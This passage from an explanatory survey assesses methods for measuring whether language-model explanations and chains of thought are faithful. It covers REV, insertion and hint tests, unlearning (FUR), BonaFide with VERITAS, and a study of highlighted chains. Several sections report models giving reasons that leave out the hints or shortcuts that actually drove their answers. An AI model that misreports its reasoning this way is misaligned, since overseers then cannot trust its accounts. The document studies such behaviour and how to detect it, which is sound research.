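On CoS-E, explanations from a model given the correct answer scored higher than the human-written explanations it had learned from, which fits the complaints about the quality of the human explanations.

Answering first gave higher scores than explaining first, but the order may not be the cause. The model that explained first had to pick from the listed choices, while the one that answered first wrote its answer freely. Chen and colleagues expected the forced choice to weaken the connection between answer and explanation.

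The low e-SNLI scores are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the explanations are poor or that the baseline left them almost nothing to add. Chen and colleagues attribute the scores to the templates. However, REV can never exceed −log *g*′(*y* | *b*), because a probability can't be higher than 1, and on e-SNLI the baseline sentence states the label in words, as in "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." If the baseline alone gave the correct label a probability of 0.92, a perfect explanation would score only about 0.08.

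On ECQA, REV matched human judgments better than the older measures did. Crowdworkers rated how much each explanation added for 230 questions, and their ratings put the four sources of explanations in the same order as REV. Leakage-adjusted simulatability and the quality score used by Wiegreffe and colleagues both ranked explanations generated before the answer above those generated after it. They also gave high scores to the baseline sentences, which were designed to contain no new information.

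A high REV score doesn't mean that an explanation is true. For a question about where to put a car near your house, the human explanation that a driveway is near the house scored 0.48, and the irrelevant sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. The gap was much wider on average. Chen and colleagues took such sentences from a knowledge base for 250 ECQA answers, and they averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations.

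A high score also does not mean that the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 77% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly and LaMDA answered 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. Both models usually gave support for the answer they chose, whether or not it was correct.

REV also can't show whether a model used the information in its explanation, because the two evaluators are separate models that never examine the one being explained. In the example above, the sentence about Porto would score 0.41 even if the model that wrote it had guessed the answer from the surname.

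### Noise and shared words

Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a model's answers and explanations are connected internally. They describe both as minimum requirements, so a model could pass both tests and still write unfaithful explanations.

Their first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the same computation produces the answer and the explanation, both should fail at about the same noise level. If only one fails, the two can't be strongly connected.

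On CoS-E v1.0, the quality of both answers and explanations stayed stable until the noise variance reached 15, and had fallen sharply by 20. For the hamburger question, the model still gave a sensible explanation at 15, but at 20 it produced "a hamburger is a hamburger". Wiegreffe and colleagues found the same pattern on the other two datasets.

This is weak evidence of a connection. The answer and the explanation depend on the same encoder, so enough noise will ruin both even if they rely on different parts of the input. The quality score also makes them more likely to fail together, because it measures how well an explanation helps another model find the *correct* answer. When noise makes the model answer incorrectly, an explanation that fits the incorrect answer scores poorly.

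Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on ECQA, but the REV scores followed a different pattern. As the noise increased, the model that answered first made more mistakes, but its explanations kept roughly the same average REV score up to a variance of 20. For the housework question, it switched from "get tired" to "backache" and explained that backache "is a condition of being tired". The explanation changed along with the answer, which suggests a connection, but we'd expect that kind of connection if the model were justifying whatever answer it had just given.

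The second test, feature importance agreement, looks at which input words matter for each output. For input token *i* with vector *x*ᵢ, the importance score adds up gradients over the output tokens *k*:

> importance(*i*) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ / ∂*x*ᵢ‖₁

Here ℓₖ is the model's raw score for output token *k*, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the vector's elements. A word's importance for the answer is the sum over the answer's tokens, and its importance for the explanation is the sum over the explanation's tokens.

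Wiegreffe and colleagues then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by one of these scores, retrained the model on the masked text and measured the effect on the *other* output. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation lowered answer accuracy more than masking random words did. The reverse also held, on all three datasets. Retraining mostly avoids testing a model on broken text unlike its training data, but the results come from new models rather than the original one.

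Suppose a model answers with the first place named in the Harbour Clock passage, then explains that it looked up the author. "Porto" would matter for both the answer and the explanation, so the model could do well on this test even though its explanation is false. The test is more likely to expose a model that answers from the surname and writes its explanation from the word "Porto".

### A word that changes the answer

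Atanasova and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct check, which Yuan and colleagues later used. It inserts a random adjective before a noun in the input. If the answer changes, the inserted word caused the change, so the new explanation should mention that word.

Suppose inserting "Nordic" before "Porto" changes a model's answer from "Portugal" to "Norway". The explanation "Reis was born in Porto, which is in Norway" fails the test because it leaves out the word that changed the answer. If the insertion doesn't change the answer, the test gives no result.

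Yuan and colleagues tried 16 insertions for each example and counted the example as unfaithful if even one changed the answer without appearing in the new explanation. If *u* is the number of unfaithful examples, *c* the number whose answer changed at least once and *n* the total, they report two rates:

> rate among changed answers = *u* / *c*
>
> overall rate = *u* / *n*

If the answer changes in 400 of 1,000 examples and the explanation is unfaithful in 200 of those, the rate of unfaithful explanations is 50% among the changed answers and 20% overall. The overall rate can fall because the explanations get better or because the answers become harder to change, so a model whose answers never changed would have an overall rate of zero even if its explanations were bad.

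The test also looks only for the exact word, so an explanation that mentioned Scandinavia but not "Nordic" would fail. A model could also pass by repeating any unexpected adjective in its explanation, even if the explanation didn't present that word as part of its reasoning.

Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2024 that tests like these measure self-consistency. Such tests check whether a model's outputs fit together when the input changes, but don't compare an explanation with the computation behind the answer. The objection applies fully to the insertion and noise tests. It applies only partly to feature importance agreement, because gradients come from inside the model, though they are traced back only to words in the input.

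Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If an inserted word changed the answer and the explanation doesn't reflect that word at all, the explanation left out something that mattered. But passing can't confirm that the model used a recalled fact such as "Porto is in Portugal", because the fact isn't in the input and the test can't alter it. To check that part of an explanation, we would have to look inside the model, as NeuroFaith does for bridge entities, or change what the model recalls.

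### Building highlights into the explanation

If highlights are better tied to a model's answer than free text is, they might make its explanations more faithful. Sun's thesis includes two systems based on this idea. The first is G-TEx, which Yuan and colleagues built in four steps:

1. Train a T5 or BART model to predict answers only.
2. Use its attention weights to extract highlighted words, pairs of words or pairs of spans.
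3. Turn the highlights into a graph in which each token is a node and lines connect the highlighted tokens.
4. Add a layer that passes information along these lines to a second model, and train this model to produce both an answer and an explanation.

In the version they report most fully, the added layer combines each token's vector *h* with the average of its neighbours' vectors:

> new *h* = *σ*(*W*[*h*, average of neighbours' *h*])

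The brackets join the two vectors end to end, *W* is a matrix of learned weights and *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. If the graph connects "author", "Reis" and "Porto", each word's vector picks up information from the other two before the model writes anything.

In G-TEx, the highlights come from one model, and a second model gives the answer and explanation. The method may lead the second model to use the highlighted words, but the highlights were not extracted from that model's answers.

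Yuan and colleagues tested G-TEx with the insertion test on e-SNLI and on ComVE, where the model must choose which of two statements goes against common sense. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful examples overall and, in brackets, among changed answers; lower is better.

| Model and dataset | No highlights | Single words | Word pairs | Span pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, e-SNLI | 17.7 (47.7) | 11.1 (33.8) | 11.0 (34.3) | 10.1 (33.3) |
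| BART, e-SNLI | 22.5 (57.7) | 14.8 (44.7) | 15.7 (46.9) | 14.6 (45.2) |
| T5, ComVE | 69.0 (92.4) | 57.5 (90.5) | 76.9 (87.5) | 76.4 (89.6) |
| BART, ComVE | 70.5 (91.1) | 58.3 (87.9) | 68.1 (88.2) | 63.8 (94.3) |

On e-SNLI, both rates fell with every kind of highlight, so the explanations got better at mentioning the words that changed the answer. More than half of the improvement in T5's overall rate didn't require the graph. The rate fell to 13.2% when Yuan and colleagues just listed the important words from the span pairs at the end of the input.

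The largest improvement in the table is for BART on ComVE with single words, where the overall rate fell by 12.2 points. Among examples whose answer changed, the rate fell by only 3.2 points. Dividing the overall rate by this rate gives the share of examples whose answer changed, which fell from about 77% to 66%. The improvement therefore came mostly from answers changing less often. The same is true of T5 on ComVE, where about nine in ten examples with a changed answer were still unfaithful.

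For T5 on ComVE, word pairs and span pairs made the overall rate worse. G-TEx draws pairs only between the first and second parts of an input. In ComVE, the first part is always the same question and the second part contains both statements, so the pairs can't connect the statements that the model has to compare. Pairs suit e-SNLI much better because its two sentences are in separate parts.

On ECQA, the best version of T5 had an overall rate of 21.2%, and most versions of G-TEx improved on the baselines. With BART, every method had a rate of 100%, including the one without highlights, so the test can't be used to compare them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to the difficulty of the dataset and BART's vulnerability to inserted words.

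### Explaining why a model is unsure

T5 and BART are small, old models. CLUE, the second system, works with more recent ones and requires no training. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed it for claims with several pieces of evidence, which may conflict. The explanation has to give the reasons for the model's uncertainty about its verdict rather than justify the verdict.

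CLUE first measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for three verdicts (supported, refuted or neutral):

> uncertainty = −Σ *p*(verdict) × log *p*(verdict)

A model split evenly between two verdicts has an uncertainty of 0.69. If it gives one verdict a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each, its uncertainty is 0.39. CLUE then uses the community-finding method described earlier to extract pairs of spans from the model's attention weights. This time, pairs can also connect two pieces of evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

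The three highest-scoring pairs go into the prompt, and the model gives its verdict followed by an explanation. A second version also steers the model's attention by multiplying the weight on every token outside the selected spans by 0.01, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. It does this in 100 attention heads chosen for their effect on uncertainty. If the spans had 20% of a head's attention before, they have about 96% afterwards.

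GPT-4o labels the pairs, so an explanation can report a conflict that the model being explained did not detect. CLUE also steers the model while it produces its verdict and explanation, so the explanation comes from a somewhat different computation from the one used to measure uncertainty and extract the pairs.

To test CLUE, Sun and colleagues adapted the insertion test. They measured how much each inserted word changed the model's uncertainty and correlated that change with whether the explanation mentioned the word. A score of zero means explanations mention influential and uninfluential words equally often. The ordinary prompt in the comparison asked for the same kind of explanation but supplied no pairs.

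| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | CLUE, pairs in the prompt | CLUE, with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

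Explanations from the ordinary prompt mentioned influential words less often than uninfluential ones, and CLUE corrected this in every case. But the corrected scores are still tiny, as even a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Four of the six steered results were statistically significant, though the calculation treated 7,200 altered inputs as independent when they came from 600 examples.

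The explanations also left out most of the span pairs that CLUE supplied. With steering, Qwen's explanations covered 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer, and 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied. When Sun and colleagues checked 150 HealthVer pairs by hand, 35 had an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabeled 21 pairs, and 13 of these errors appeared in explanations.

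Twelve people then ranked Qwen's explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. They ranked a CLUE explanation first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality. Random ranking would have put one first 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE.

Steered explanations had better faithfulness scores in all six comparisons, but participants ranked unsteered ones slightly higher for overall quality. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering keeps the text close to the supplied pairs, including the fragmentary ones, while unsteered explanations can include other points that readers find important. Agreement between participants was moderate to low, so the evidence for a trade-off between faithfulness and what people find helpful is only tentative.

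## Does a chain of thought show the steps that produced the answer?

A model that reasons before it answers the Harbour Clock question might write:

> The author of The Harbour Clock is Ana Reis. She was born in Porto. Porto is in Portugal. The answer is Portugal.

The third sentence of the chain of thought states the fact that is missing from the passage, which no highlight on the passage could include. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so the answer can now depend on that sentence. We can also delete, edit or highlight the sentence, as we can with any sentence in the passage.

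Writing down the steps may also help the model get from one to the next. Biran and colleagues found that a model could identify a bridge entity too late for its remaining layers to retrieve the next fact. Once the model has written "Porto", it can look up the country starting from its first layer.

But the model can still see the passage. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one direct. A select-then-predict model blocks the direct route by hiding the rest of the input from the predictor. An ordinary chain of thought leaves that route open, so a model could write all four sentences above and still get "Portugal" from the surname Reis.

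### Planted hints

Suppose the prompt also contains a note that a professor thinks the answer is Spain. If a model answers "Portugal" without the note and "Spain" with it, the note changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. This is like the insertion test for free-text explanations, except that the inserted text suggests a particular answer.

Turpin and colleagues published tests of this kind in 2023. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), the models justified biased answers without mentioning what had biased them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often chains of thought mention a hint that influenced the answer, and found low rates.

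Angdembay and colleagues reproduce an example in which Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong option, E, on an algebra problem. When given a hint that pointed to the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint, so a reader could not tell from the text that the hint had changed the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about the rest of the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that, for some models, at least half of the chains that fail a hint test count as faithful on another measure. It attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to chains being incomplete. In the version published in 2026, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the absence of hint words doesn't by itself prove a chain unfaithful.

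They also found, according to Angdembay and colleagues, that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it. After reading the professor's note, for instance, a model might write "Porto is in Spain" and then answer "Spain" because of that sentence. The chain shows the false step that led to the answer but not why the model wrote that step. A reader can therefore use the chain to check the argument, but not to find out whether the professor's opinion swayed the model.

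### Cutting and editing the chain

Other tests alter the chain itself. Lanham and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut, corrupted and reworded the reasoning of Claude models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four versions:

- *Early answering* stops the chain before it reaches the answer, for example after "She was born in Porto", and asks for the answer immediately.
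- *Adding a mistake* changes one step, for example to "She was born in Oslo", and lets the model rewrite the rest.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning without changing its meaning, and again lets the model write the rest.
- *Filler* replaces the whole chain with meaningless symbols, such as rows of dots.

In each case, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer:

> score = *p*(answer | original chain) − *p*(answer | altered chain)

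If the answer depends on the chain's content, the score should be high for early answering, mistakes and filler, and close to zero for paraphrasing.

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) ran the mistake test on four small open models. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that also require common knowledge, a mistake changed LLaMA-3-8B's answer in only 18.0% of cases. Across all four models and five datasets, the figure ranged from 16.2% to 65.5%.

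A low figure is hard to interpret when the step is a fact the model has memorized. Suppose we change "Porto is in Portugal" to "Porto is in Spain", and the model still answers "Portugal". It may have answered without using the chain, or it may have corrected the error from memory. In the second case, the original sentence accurately stated a fact the model was using, but the test result counts as evidence that it didn't.

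A changed answer is ambiguous too. The model may have followed the false sentence in the chain over its stored knowledge, even if it would have reached "Portugal" without any chain. Tutek and colleagues therefore say that such tests measure *contextual* faithfulness, meaning how closely the answer follows the written text. They argue that testing whether a step matches what the model has stored requires changing the model.

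### Erasing a step from the model

Their method, FUR, tries to make a model forget one written step at a time. For the Harbour Clock, it would work like this:

1. The model writes its chain of thought, and FUR splits the chain into sentences.
2. FUR retrains a copy of the model so that it becomes less likely to produce the content words of one sentence, such as "Porto is in Portugal". The retraining also includes unrelated sentences, on which the copy should behave as before.
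3. The copy answers the question *without* writing a chain.
4. FUR repeats this for every other sentence, each time starting from the original model.

If forgetting any one of the sentences changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. A finer score, for a single step *i*, is the fall in the probability of the original answer *y*:

> score(*i*) = *p*(*y* | original model) − *p*(*y* | model after forgetting step *i*)

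Making LLaMA-3-8B forget a step changed its answer on 44.3% of OpenBookQA questions, while adding a mistake changed it on 18.0%. The altered copies of the model otherwise seemed intact, since their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Tutek and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, because a model may have several ways to reach an answer and need only one of them.

The copy answers without a chain so that no written text can interfere. FUR therefore tests whether the chain describes the knowledge behind the model's direct answer, not whether an answer that follows a chain depends on that chain. Tutek and colleagues could use only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, and they had to assume that it also reasoned the same way in both cases.

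There is a more basic problem, which is that retraining can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the forgotten fact. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the procedure with two controls. In one, the model had to forget an irrelevant sentence from another question's chain. In the other, it had to forget the words of the real step in a random order. The table shows how often LLaMA-3-8B's answer changed, in percent:

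| Dataset | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In one case, the model correctly chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light, but changed its answer after forgetting a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

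Irrelevant text therefore produced about 60% as many changes as the real steps. The remaining 14-point gap is evidence that the content of the steps matters, but much weaker evidence than the original figure appeared to be.

Part of the problem is that FUR passes a chain if forgetting just one of its sentences changes the answer. If forgetting any sentence had a 5% chance of spuriously changing the answer, a five-step chain would pass 23% of the time and a ten-step chain 40% of the time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of steps for both the controls and the real steps. The gap between controls and real steps was also much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one. They suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, though they haven't tested this.

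FUR also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and it takes a lot of compute when a chain runs to thousands of tokens. A less compute-intensive approach leaves the model unchanged and compares its chain with what interpretability tools find inside the model, as NeuroFaith does for explanations written after the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* proposes a score for this kind of agreement and applies it to two-hop questions, among other tasks.

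### Do the tests measure the same thing?

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues built FaithMATE to check this. It samples several chains for each question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one, and scores the trained model on the other tests.

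Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, OpenBookQA and the logic puzzles of LogiQA. When they trained a model on one of the four chain-editing tests, its score on another improved in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. We'd expect about 36 if the training had no systematic effect. The tests therefore have something in common, but a gain on one is poor evidence of a gain on another.

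The clearest conflict was between the mistake and paraphrasing tests. Training models to respond more to mistakes worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model that reacts more strongly to every edit of the chain will do better on the mistake test, where its answer should change, and worse on the paraphrasing test, where its answer should stay the same.

Training on an unlearning score carried over to other tests more reliably, improving their scores in 47 of 55 cases. These were the four chain-editing tests and CC-SHAP, which checks, without editing anything, whether the same input words mattered for the chain and for the answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better training target. However, their unlearning score doesn't subtract the effect of forgetting irrelevant text, so it may partly reward models that are easy to disturb.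 It does avoid the problem with long chains, because it uses the *share* of steps that change the answer when forgotten.

A higher score can also come from a change that has little to do with reporting the model's reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly picked a spa trip as good for health, but wrote in its chain of thought that spa trips might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip involves rest, which fits both the answer and the fact supplied with the question. The new chain supports the answer better, but we can't tell from the text whether it describes more accurately how the model chose that answer. Training also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA in every configuration, so some of the score gains may come from models getting better at answering the questions.

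### Chains with a known cause

These comparisons can't show which test is right, because nobody knows what the models were really doing. BonaFide, a benchmark by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), provides chains with known labels. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe the part they used in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Each question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the benchmark keeps only the chains that end in that answer, so the model probably followed the hint. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or invents another source for the answer.

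For the Harbour Clock, the hint might be an error message that gives the wrong answer, "Norway". If the model then answers "Norway", its chain of thought is faithful if it cites the message, but not if it gives "Reis was born in Oslo" as the reason instead. The model could have made the same mistake without the hint, but that is unlikely when the question has many possible wrong answers.

According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that tests based on altering the text did worse than chance on labels constructed this way.

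VERITAS, Wang and colleagues' system, checks hidden states for signs of unfaithfulness using the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for linking hidden states to words a model is disposed to produce. VERITAS divides each chain into five parts and compares the average hidden states of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question at each layer. It then finds words that the lens associates with the faithful chains, and trains a simple classifier on how strongly a new chain's hidden states match those words and how the match changes across layers and along the chain.

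The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful chains, for 1,016 BonaFide chains. Since 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful, a detector that labeled every chain unfaithful would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.875 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | With Qwen3-4B | With Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | 0.537 | 0.522 |
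| Small language model as judge | 0.581 | 0.425 |
| Best simple classifier of hidden states | 0.819 | 0.789 |
| VERITAS | 0.852 | 0.884 |

VERITAS does best, though a simpler classifier comes fairly close. Ten different models wrote the chains, but Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of a separate model, Qwen3 or Llama, as it processed the finished text. VERITAS therefore can't be measuring the original computation on this benchmark. It must be detecting something in the text of the question and chain that shows up when another model processes them.

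That something could be simple, because the label depends on whether the chain acknowledges the hint, which is visible in the text. The words that best separated faithful from unfaithful chains included "text", "provided" and "statement", as we might expect if faithful chains refer to material in the prompt. The judges' weak results don't rule this out, because the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger test would use hidden states recorded while a model wrote its own chain, and labels that a reader couldn't work out from the text.

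Like the insertion test, BonaFide can't check whether a model used a fact it recalled, because BonaFide's hints are in the prompt.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, took the other approach to labels and had people judge individual chains. Angdembay and colleagues divided 1,303 of these chains according to whether the final answer was right:

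| Final answer | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

So 69% of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers. This makes it easy to overrate a detector, because one that only recognized wrong answers would appear to recognize unfaithful reasoning. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, and 0.5 is chance. Calling every chain with a wrong answer suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.70, and none of the automatic measures that Angdembay and colleagues tested did clearly better.

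Some automatic measures were modestly informative for chains with right answers, but none was detectably better than chance for chains with wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was more reliable on chains with right answers (0.83), where unfaithfulness was less common, than on chains with wrong answers (0.68).

One standard measure pointed the wrong way. It removes each of the *T* steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer *a*:

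> score = (1/*T*) × Σᵢ |*p*(*a* | chain) − *p*(*a* | chain without step *i*)|

Among chains with right answers, those that people judged faithful had a lower average score (0.230) than those they judged to be after-the-fact justifications (0.405), although a high score is supposed to indicate a faithful chain. Over the 633 chains with this score, the AUROC was 0.349, significantly worse than guessing.

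Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so its answer hardly changes. In The Harbour Clock, a model that can recall the geography will still answer "Portugal" after we delete "Porto is in Portugal". The measure will rate that sentence as unimportant *because* the model recalls the fact so reliably.

The human labels could also be at fault. Annotators judge a chain by reading it, so they may call it faithful because it is a good argument. A judge model that reads the same text would tend to share their mistakes, which may inflate its score. But the reversal also appeared on chains where Angdembay and colleagues had planted hints and could see from the changed answers that the hints had mattered, so it is unlikely to come only from the annotators' preference for good arguments.

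### Tracing an answer back through the chain

A chain of thought can also make highlights on the original input misleading. Suppose we delete "Porto" from the passage but keep the written chain fixed. The chain still contains "Porto is in Portugal", so the probability of "Portugal" might fall only from 0.97 to 0.96. Token ablation would give "Porto" a score of 0.01, even though the model may have generated that step because "Porto" was in the passage.

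*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for models that answer questions about images. VTRACE follows influence from the input to the answer through the written tokens. It first estimates each token's direct influence on every later token, using attention weights and the vectors that the attention heads pass along. It then multiplies the direct influences along each path from an input word to the answer and adds up the products for all the paths.

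Here are some invented weights for the Harbour Clock, scaled so that the largest is 1:

| From | To the written "Portugal" | To the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Porto" in the passage | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "country" in the question | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Written "Portugal" | – | 1.0 |

A highlight based only on the direct weights would rank "country" (0.3) above "Porto" (0.1). Adding the path through the written step reverses the order:

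> "Porto": 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.9
>
> "country": 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.4

With longer chains, there are too many paths to list by hand. If *Ŵ* is the table of direct weights between all tokens, then *Ŵ*² contains the totals for all paths with two links, *Ŵ*³ for those with three, and so on. VTRACE multiplies each link by a constant *γ* and adds everything up:

> *R* = *γŴ* + *γ*²*Ŵ*² + *γ*³*Ŵ*³ + … = (*I* − *γŴ*)⁻¹ − *I*

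Here *I* is the identity matrix. The sum has finitely many terms because tokens influence only later tokens, so no path can loop. The example above used *γ* = 1. With *γ* = 0.5, "Porto" still leads, by 0.25 to 0.175, but below about 0.29 the indirect path has so little weight that "country" comes first again. The highlight therefore depends partly on the chosen value of *γ*.

The method also scores the written tokens by multiplying what flows out of a token by one plus what flows in. In the example, the written "Portugal" gets (1 + 0.8 + 0.1) × 1.0 = 1.9, more than any input word. A highlight over both the passage and the chain could mark "Porto" and the sentence about where Porto is, which a highlight on the passage alone can't do.

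In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model's response depended on an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct weights ranked the relevant image patch 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. On six sets of visual questions, VTRACE did better on average than seven other attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests. Those tests mostly measured the likelihood of the entire response, including the reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the final answer. How well the method works on text alone is an open question.

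Path sums could help with the model that guesses from a surname. Its chain might be identical to the one at the start of this section, but the largest weight into the written "Portugal" should come from "Reis" rather than "Porto". However, the weights are estimates, and VTRACE discards negative ones, so it can't show that a word counted against an answer. To confirm the result, we could change "Porto" to "Lima" in the passage and have the model write a new chain. If it still writes "Portugal", then "Porto" didn't lead it to that answer.

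## Which format helps people judge an answer?

Someone who gets an answer from a model usually wants to know whether it is right, which is a different question from how the model reached it. Suppose a model answers "Spain" to the Harbour Clock question because it relies on the premise that Porto is in Spain, and its explanation includes that premise. The explanation is faithful, but it helps a reader reject the answer only if the reader notices that the premise is false. Simulatability doesn't measure whether an explanation helps readers spot errors, because an observer can predict a wrong answer without realizing it is wrong.

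An explanation can help people judge answers faster, accept more of the right ones or reject more of the wrong ones. Studies have to measure these effects separately, because people who accepted every answer at a glance would save time and reject no right answers, but would also catch no errors.

### Highlights inside a chain of thought

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) combined highlights with written reasoning in a format called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first copies the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and tags phrases that refer to those facts with the same numbers. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can match a phrase in the reasoning with its source in the question.

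This format needs only a prompt with eight worked examples, the new question and an instruction to tag the phrases most relevant to answering it. Nguyen and colleagues tagged 15 examples by hand, then had GPT-4o use them as a guide to produce eight examples for each dataset. They counted a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it. As with other prompted highlights, the tags may not mark what the model relied on.

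Every tag in the reasoning has to match one in the question. In the Harbour Clock example, "Ana Reis" and "born in Porto" would be coloured, but "Porto is in Portugal" would stay plain. Calculated results also stay plain, because they are new information. Missing colour could therefore warn a reader that a statement has no source in the input, but recalled facts, calculations and ordinary linking phrases would all look the same.

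One StrategyQA question asks whether a llama could give birth twice during the War in Vietnam of 1945–46. With an ordinary chain of thought, a model used the dates of the later war, 1955 to 1975, and answered yes. With HoT, it used the dates in the question and correctly answered no. But it also assumed that llamas give birth at most once a year, which the question doesn't mention, and that "1945–46" covers only one year, when it could cover almost two. Highlighting the dates doesn't help a reader check either assumption.

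On StrategyQA, HoT improved the accuracy of all five large models tested, which date from 2024. Llama-3.1-70B gained 15.1 percentage points, and the others gained between 1.5 and 3.2. Two smaller models got worse, by 4.5 and 5.7 points. To separate the effect of the tags from that of copying out the question, Nguyen and colleagues tested four of the large models on 400 of the questions:

| Model | Ordinary chain of thought (%) | Question copied without tags (%) | HoT (%) |
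| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 75.25 | 80.75 | 79.50 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 81.00 | 83.50 | 82.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.00 | 78.00 | 87.00 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 83.25 | 86.25 | 87.50 |

For both Gemini models, copying the question without tags worked slightly better than HoT. The tags added nine points for the smaller Llama model and about one for the larger. Copying the question therefore accounts for much of the improvement in three of the four models, so better answers are only weak evidence that the highlights are good.

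### Faster judgements, but more errors accepted

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the coloured highlights help people check answers. Each of 63 students judged whether 10 answers were correct, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper or outside sources. The answers came from a pool of 120 responses, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Some students saw only responses with highlights, and the others saw only responses with the highlights removed.

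| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

The students were about a quarter faster with highlights and accepted more of the right answers. But they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. The highlights made them more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

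The time limit may have exaggerated both differences in accuracy. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues counted the student as having judged the answer wrong. The students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Individual scores also varied widely, with reported spreads of 20 to 30 points. If these are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, the six-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

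Whether highlights help overall depends on how often the model is right. If *m* is the share of its answers that are right,

> share judged correctly = *m* × (score on right answers) + (1 − *m*) × (score on wrong answers)

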